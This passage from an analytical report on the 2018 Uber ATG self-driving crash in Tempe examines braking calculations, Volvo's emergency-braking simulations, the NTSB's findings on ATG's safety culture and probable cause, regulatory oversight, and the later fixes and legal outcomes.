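The car would cover the 22.3 metres in just over 1.2 seconds, before the brakes reached the 7 m/s² cap. It would hit Herzberg at about 15.5 m/s (35 mph), compared with the actual 39 mph.

ATG later raised the limit on build-up to 20 m/s³. The brakes then reach the cap in 0.35 seconds, during which the car travels 6.6 metres and slows to 18.1 m/s. That leaves 15.7 metres of full braking:

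impact speed = √(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) ≈ 10.4 m/s, or 23 mph

Both estimates are slightly too high because the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn. Accounting for that lowers them to roughly 31 and 22 mph.

Removing only one of ATG's two restrictions would have changed very little. Without the delay, the alert would have sounded a second earlier, but the system still would not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. If ATG had kept the delay but allowed braking to soften the impact, the brakes would have had 0.2 seconds to work. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, they would have reduced the car's speed by about 0.2 mph.

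Late recognition mattered even more. Under ATG's limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The system had already labelled Herzberg a bicycle at 2.5 seconds. If it had also predicted that she would keep crossing, it could have stopped in time without exceeding its limits, and the situation would never have counted as an emergency. Late recognition, the gentle build-up of braking and the one-second delay therefore all contributed to the severity of the crash.

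An outside estimate from 2018 is close to the 23 mph figure, but for a different reason. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*. That matches constant braking at 6.5 m/s², the threshold in the preliminary report, without allowing time for braking force to build up. The software's limit on how quickly braking could build up was not yet public, so the estimate is too optimistic for the car's actual software.

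### Whether Volvo's system would have prevented the crash

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

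Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before ATG's system recognised the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome comes from how the two systems were set to brake.

Volvo's simulation probably overstates how well its system would have performed. Volvo ran it with ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The crash car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which City Safety could respond to people. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that would leave an impact speed of 13 to 15 mph, compared with under 10 mph in the simulation.

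Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, ran a track test that did not depend on assuming ideal sensors. It drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the crash car towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, which avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, somewhat slower than the Tempe car. Volvo's City Safety system would very likely have made the Tempe collision much less severe and might well have prevented it.

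### The case for the restrictions

Uber had a reasonable argument for some protection against false braking. A developmental system makes many mistakes, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it. Most of the recorded crashes involving ATG's self-driving cars were already rear-end collisions. The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective".

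The false-alarm argument is weaker for the rule that applied after the delay. By then the system had spent a second checking the hazard, which made a false alarm less likely, and any real collision was closer. The argument also doesn't apply to the deactivation of Volvo's system, which ATG and Volvo attributed to the radar and brake conflicts.

The NTSB mainly objected that ATG had removed safeguards without fully replacing them. ATG's system braked with less than the car's full force and would not brake hard to soften an impact, so in some respects it protected people less well than the system ATG had switched off. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, and she was alone and looking at her phone. Each restriction had a plausible technical reason, but ATG had no formal process for assessing their combined risk.

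### The fixes

ATG resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. By then, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking stayed on while ATG's system was driving. ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command braking. These changes resolved, within nine months of the crash, the conflicts that had been the reason for switching off Volvo's system.

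ATG had also shortened the one-second delay in stages and then removed it. The system now braked in an emergency even if it could only soften the collision, and its braking could build up four times as fast. It kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, ATG had planned some of these changes before the crash.

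ATG told investigators that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. This is encouraging but weak evidence about how the software would behave at 45 mph in Tempe, because ATG's cars were driving at no more than 25 mph on a single short loop.

At the NTSB's request, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It began controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash. ATG ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew well, so the result does not show how reliably the software would handle other people crossing. It does support the view that better path prediction alone would have prevented the Tempe crash,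 since a car that starts braking four seconds ahead does not need emergency braking.

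## What the federal investigation found about the organisation

The NTSB investigates transport accidents to find their probable causes and recommend ways to prevent more. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using its accident reports as evidence. It also works with the organisations involved. Volvo, ATG and the Arizona Department of Transportation were formal parties to the Tempe investigation, and ATG's head of system safety belonged to the NTSB group that studied ATG's operations. This gives investigators access to records and expertise but makes them somewhat less independent.

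### ATG's safety culture

By safety culture, the NTSB means the shared values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety. Values are hard to inspect, so the NTSB largely looked for the components of a safety management system (SMS), a formal, organisation-wide way of managing risk that is common in aviation. An SMS has four parts:

- Safety policy sets out methods, processes and responsibilities.
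- Safety risk management decides which risks need new or better controls.
- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work and looks for new risks.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

The NTSB found ATG deficient in all four. On policy, ATG had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager and was therefore responsible both for keeping the test cars running and for judging whether it was safe to run them. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, Uber's eight corporate "norms" guided safety instead. One was "We make bold bets", and none of the eight mentioned safety. Uber argued that its policies and engineering practices together amounted to a safety plan, but acknowledged that it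 had no formal one.

The NTSB reasoned that a system still in development will sometimes fail, so the danger to the public depends on the safeguards around it. ATG had weakened those safeguards by restricting emergency braking and removing the second operator from the car. It had no adequate procedure for assessing the risk of these changes when the software was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

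ATG's internal audit after the crash supports this criticism. It recommended building risk management into every phase of operations before the cars returned to public roads. It also recommended that ATG "consistently" require software to pass offline and track tests before road tests, which suggests ATG had not always done so.

Safety assurance was weak because ATG rarely checked its cabin video. Each of the 16 supervisors in Tempe was responsible for about 16 operators and held a 10-to-15-minute debrief after every shift, but a debrief reveals only what operators choose to mention. Modest sampling of the video could have caught behaviour like that on the crash trip. If each supervisor had watched one hour a week, they could have seen nearly four minutes of every operator. Tempe police counted more than 200 downward glances in about 22 minutes, or roughly nine a minute, according to KJZZ's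 *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). Four minutes of that would have been enough. (The hour a week is only an illustration, and nobody has published how she behaved on earlier trips.)

The NTSB's criticism of safety promotion is less persuasive as an explanation of the crash. ATG put its phone and disciplinary rules in a general policy booklet, and operators did not sign for them separately. But the Tempe operator had signed a form saying she had read the driver policies and would follow them, and her trainers had gone over the phone rule in June 2017. Posters beside the drivers' lounge also carried instructions not to use phones in the driver's seat. She almost certainly knew the rule, but she had little reason to think anyone would catch her breaking it.

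### A drug-testing rule that ATG did not apply

Drug testing was the NTSB's clearest example of a policy that ATG had written but mostly did not follow. The rules, modelled on those for commercial drivers, provided for tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after a crash. Enforcement varied by site, and ATG gave pre-employment tests only to people who had started by May 2017. It hired the Tempe operator the following month and never tested her. Her supervisor came to the scene immediately after the crash, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked her to take a test.

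IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that Uber admitted it had never carried out any drug checks. This contradicts the NTSB's account, which describes some pre-employment tests and is safer to use.

The NTSB found that operator impairment was not a factor in the crash. That finding rests on the judgment of a police drug-recognition expert who examined the operator at the scene and saw no grounds for a blood test. The expert was probably right, but a test under ATG's own policy would have been much stronger evidence.

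### The probable cause

The NTSB divided the causes into three levels:

- The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car's automation, because her own phone had kept drawing her eyes away "throughout the trip".
- Three failings at ATG contributed: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB attributed all three to ATG's inadequate safety culture.
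- Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

The wording about Herzberg is firmer than the analysis behind it. The NTSB considered the level of methamphetamine in her blood strong evidence of impairment. But investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, and they formally found only that drug use had "possibly" affected her crossing.

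The road layout may also have contributed to the crash. The median had a decorative brick X that looked like a footpath, although signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet north. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. The NTSB described the layout but did not list it as a cause.

### Whether the order understates Uber's part

Marc Green, writing on the human-factors site Visual Expert, calls the NTSB's conclusions "highly surprising". He argues that supervising a reliable machine is a different task from driving, and that the NTSB accepts that people are very bad at such supervision. If so, it makes little sense to call a predictable human failure the main cause and to treat the company that relied on people not to fail as a contributor. He also criticises the Tempe police report for ignoring evidence that people supervising self-driving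 cars perform worse than drivers.

The simplest defence of the order in which the NTSB listed the causes is the police conclusion, reported by KJZZ, that the crash would not have happened if the operator had been watching the road. The NTSB found, slightly more cautiously, that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg also stressed that the operator knew the phone rule. The order also follows the NTSB's earlier practice. It had included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two crashes involving partly automated cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

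But those were production cars with ordinary drivers, whereas the operator in Tempe was an employee whom ATG was responsible for supervising. The NTSB's detailed findings reflect this better than its probable-cause statement. In seven of the 19 findings, the NTSB criticises ATG's design, staffing or oversight before the crash, while only two concern the operator's inattention. One of the seven is that ATG's safety culture helped create the conditions for her "extended distraction", which makes the company partly responsible for the probable cause.

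An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, but so would Volvo's emergency braking, without any action by the operator. Asking what would have prevented the crash therefore doesn't settle whether the operator or ATG should be given more weight. The better argument for giving ATG more weight is that its failings affected every car it tested. ATG had already caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule, so having a different operator that night would not have removed the danger.

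The order in which the NTSB listed the failures is therefore reasonable as a description of which safeguard failed last, but misleading if read as a ranking of importance. Readers have taken it both ways. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, wrote that distraction "played a role", which is closer to the NTSB's description of ATG's failings than to its description of the operator's. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations that run, regulate or advise on testing, which suggests that it also saw more to fix in those organisations than in one operator's behaviour.

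### What the NTSB did not examine

The NTSB confirmed much of what the Times had reported about single operators and weak supervision. But neither its final report nor its operations report examines the 13-mile target, Khosrowshahi's planned ride or the pressure to launch a service by December. The most closely related material in either report is ATG's explanation that it moved to one operator so it could run more test cars. The operations report describes the bonus scheme for operators, but mileage was not one of the scheme's criteria.

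The NTSB judged ATG's safety culture mainly by its structures, such as plans, departments, policies and checks. This method shows which safeguards were missing but little about why managers had removed or neglected them, so the NTSB's silence on motive does not refute the one reported in the press. The newspapers relied largely on unnamed employees and leaked documents for that motive. Whatever the motive was, the NTSB established that ATG had no independent safety manager in a position to object.

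Landsberg offered his own explanation in a concurring statement six days after the NTSB adopted the report. He wrote that ATG had decided it no longer needed a second person because "everything was going so well" and the notes had become easier to take. He added that the car was performing "as well or better than expected". He called this another case of automation complacency, this time by the company.

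Landsberg's account is hard to reconcile with the Times documents, which showed the cars missing their target. It also goes beyond the NTSB's report, which does not list good performance among ATG's reasons for the change. Landsberg may have been thinking of the Tempe loop, where long stretches without a takeover were apparently common, or of serious failures, which were much rarer than takeovers. He cited no figures, so the Times documents are better evidence of how the cars performed against Uber's expectations.

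His broader point could still be right, since a long run of harmless mistakes can make managers complacent just as it can operators.

### Oversight in Arizona and Washington

Arizona's 2015 executive order on self-driving cars required that a licensed person, inside or outside the car, be able to direct it if necessary. Developers did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep operators attentive. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

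A second order took effect on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required developers testing cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement within a short time, confirming among other things that the car could bring itself to a safe state after a failure. Cars with an operator only had to follow ordinary traffic and vehicle law. ATG always had someone in the car, so it filed no statement. The state was in effect relying on the operator as much as ATG was, and had no process for checking that she did her job.

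Pennsylvania took a stricter approach in its July 2018 guidance, which the Tempe crash influenced. The guidance asked developers for a plan to deal with tired or inattentive operators. For testing above 25 mph, it required either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single operator. This condition would have applied to ATG's testing in Tempe, where cars ran at up to 45 mph with one operator. The scheme was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied, and the state had asked each for more information before granting a permit. The NTSB acknowledged that nobody had yet studied whether such state rules made testing safer.

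The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards, while states regulate drivers. A test car that drives itself under human supervision does not fit neatly into either category. NHTSA had published guidance covering 12 safety areas and invited developers to submit self-assessments, but it did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's final report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had received testing permits in California. The NTSB called the process inadequate, but it included Arizona, and not NHTSA, in its probable-cause statement.

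### How ATG changed

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state on 26 March 2018, and ATG closed the Tempe site on 23 May.

Alongside its internal audit, Uber commissioned an outside review from the law firm LeClairRyan, according to Global Legal Post's *Lawyers report on Uber self-driving safety issues*. The reviewers recommended a safety management system, a senior manager for operational safety and unannounced checks on operators. They also advised the Advanced Technologies Group, a division of more than 1,000 people, to verify that every position had an up-to-date job description.

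ATG then created a safety department under someone with long experience in safety management and hired an aviation-safety specialist to run operational safety. It separated the operational safety and training teams from the people developing and testing the cars. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

When road testing resumed in December 2018, each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. ATG also cut operators' maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four per shift, with a break after two. Operators now signed for the phone and disciplinary policies separately, and ATG gave investigators records showing that it was conducting drug tests.

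These changes addressed weaknesses that the crash exposed. The camera system probably mattered most, because detection no longer depended on colleagues or occasional spot-checks. The SMS, by contrast, could take four or five years, until about 2024, ATG's head of operational safety told investigators in May 2019. The NTSB therefore concluded only that the plans and new oversight "begin to address" the deficiencies.

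In August 2020, ATG updated its safety self-assessment and promised to publish a "Safety Case Framework" for outside review, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. That December, Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, another self-driving developer, so ATG never completed the SMS as part of Uber.

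### The recommendations and their status

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page includes closures as late as September 2024 but none for the Tempe recommendations to NHTSA or Arizona.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Complete the SMS | Closed 26 April 2024 |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell states about the crash and urge them to require applications and expert review | Closed 15 December 2020 |
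| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | No closure listed |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how developers monitor operators | No closure listed |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | No closure listed |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before granting a permit | No closure listed |

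The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber more than three years after the sale of ATG, and it can close a recommendation even if the recipient has not carried it out. The closure is therefore not evidence that ATG finished its safety management system.

NHTSA (2020) declined to make self-assessments mandatory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the fastest way to achieve transparency and safety. It still asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable. NHTSA's objection was reasonable for measures of how well a car detects and predicts other road users, which the NTSB also considered difficult. But a regulator could have exposed ATG's main weaknesses before the crash without such measures, by asking whether it had a safety manager and whether anyone checked that its operators were watching the road.

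In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA receives these reports after a crash, whereas the NTSB wanted a review of the safeguards beforehand. Arizona put its requirements for driverless cars into statute the same year, but did not adopt the application process that the NTSB had recommended for cars with an operator.

### The legal outcomes

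Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog California, 2019). In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken the case over from Maricopa County, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.
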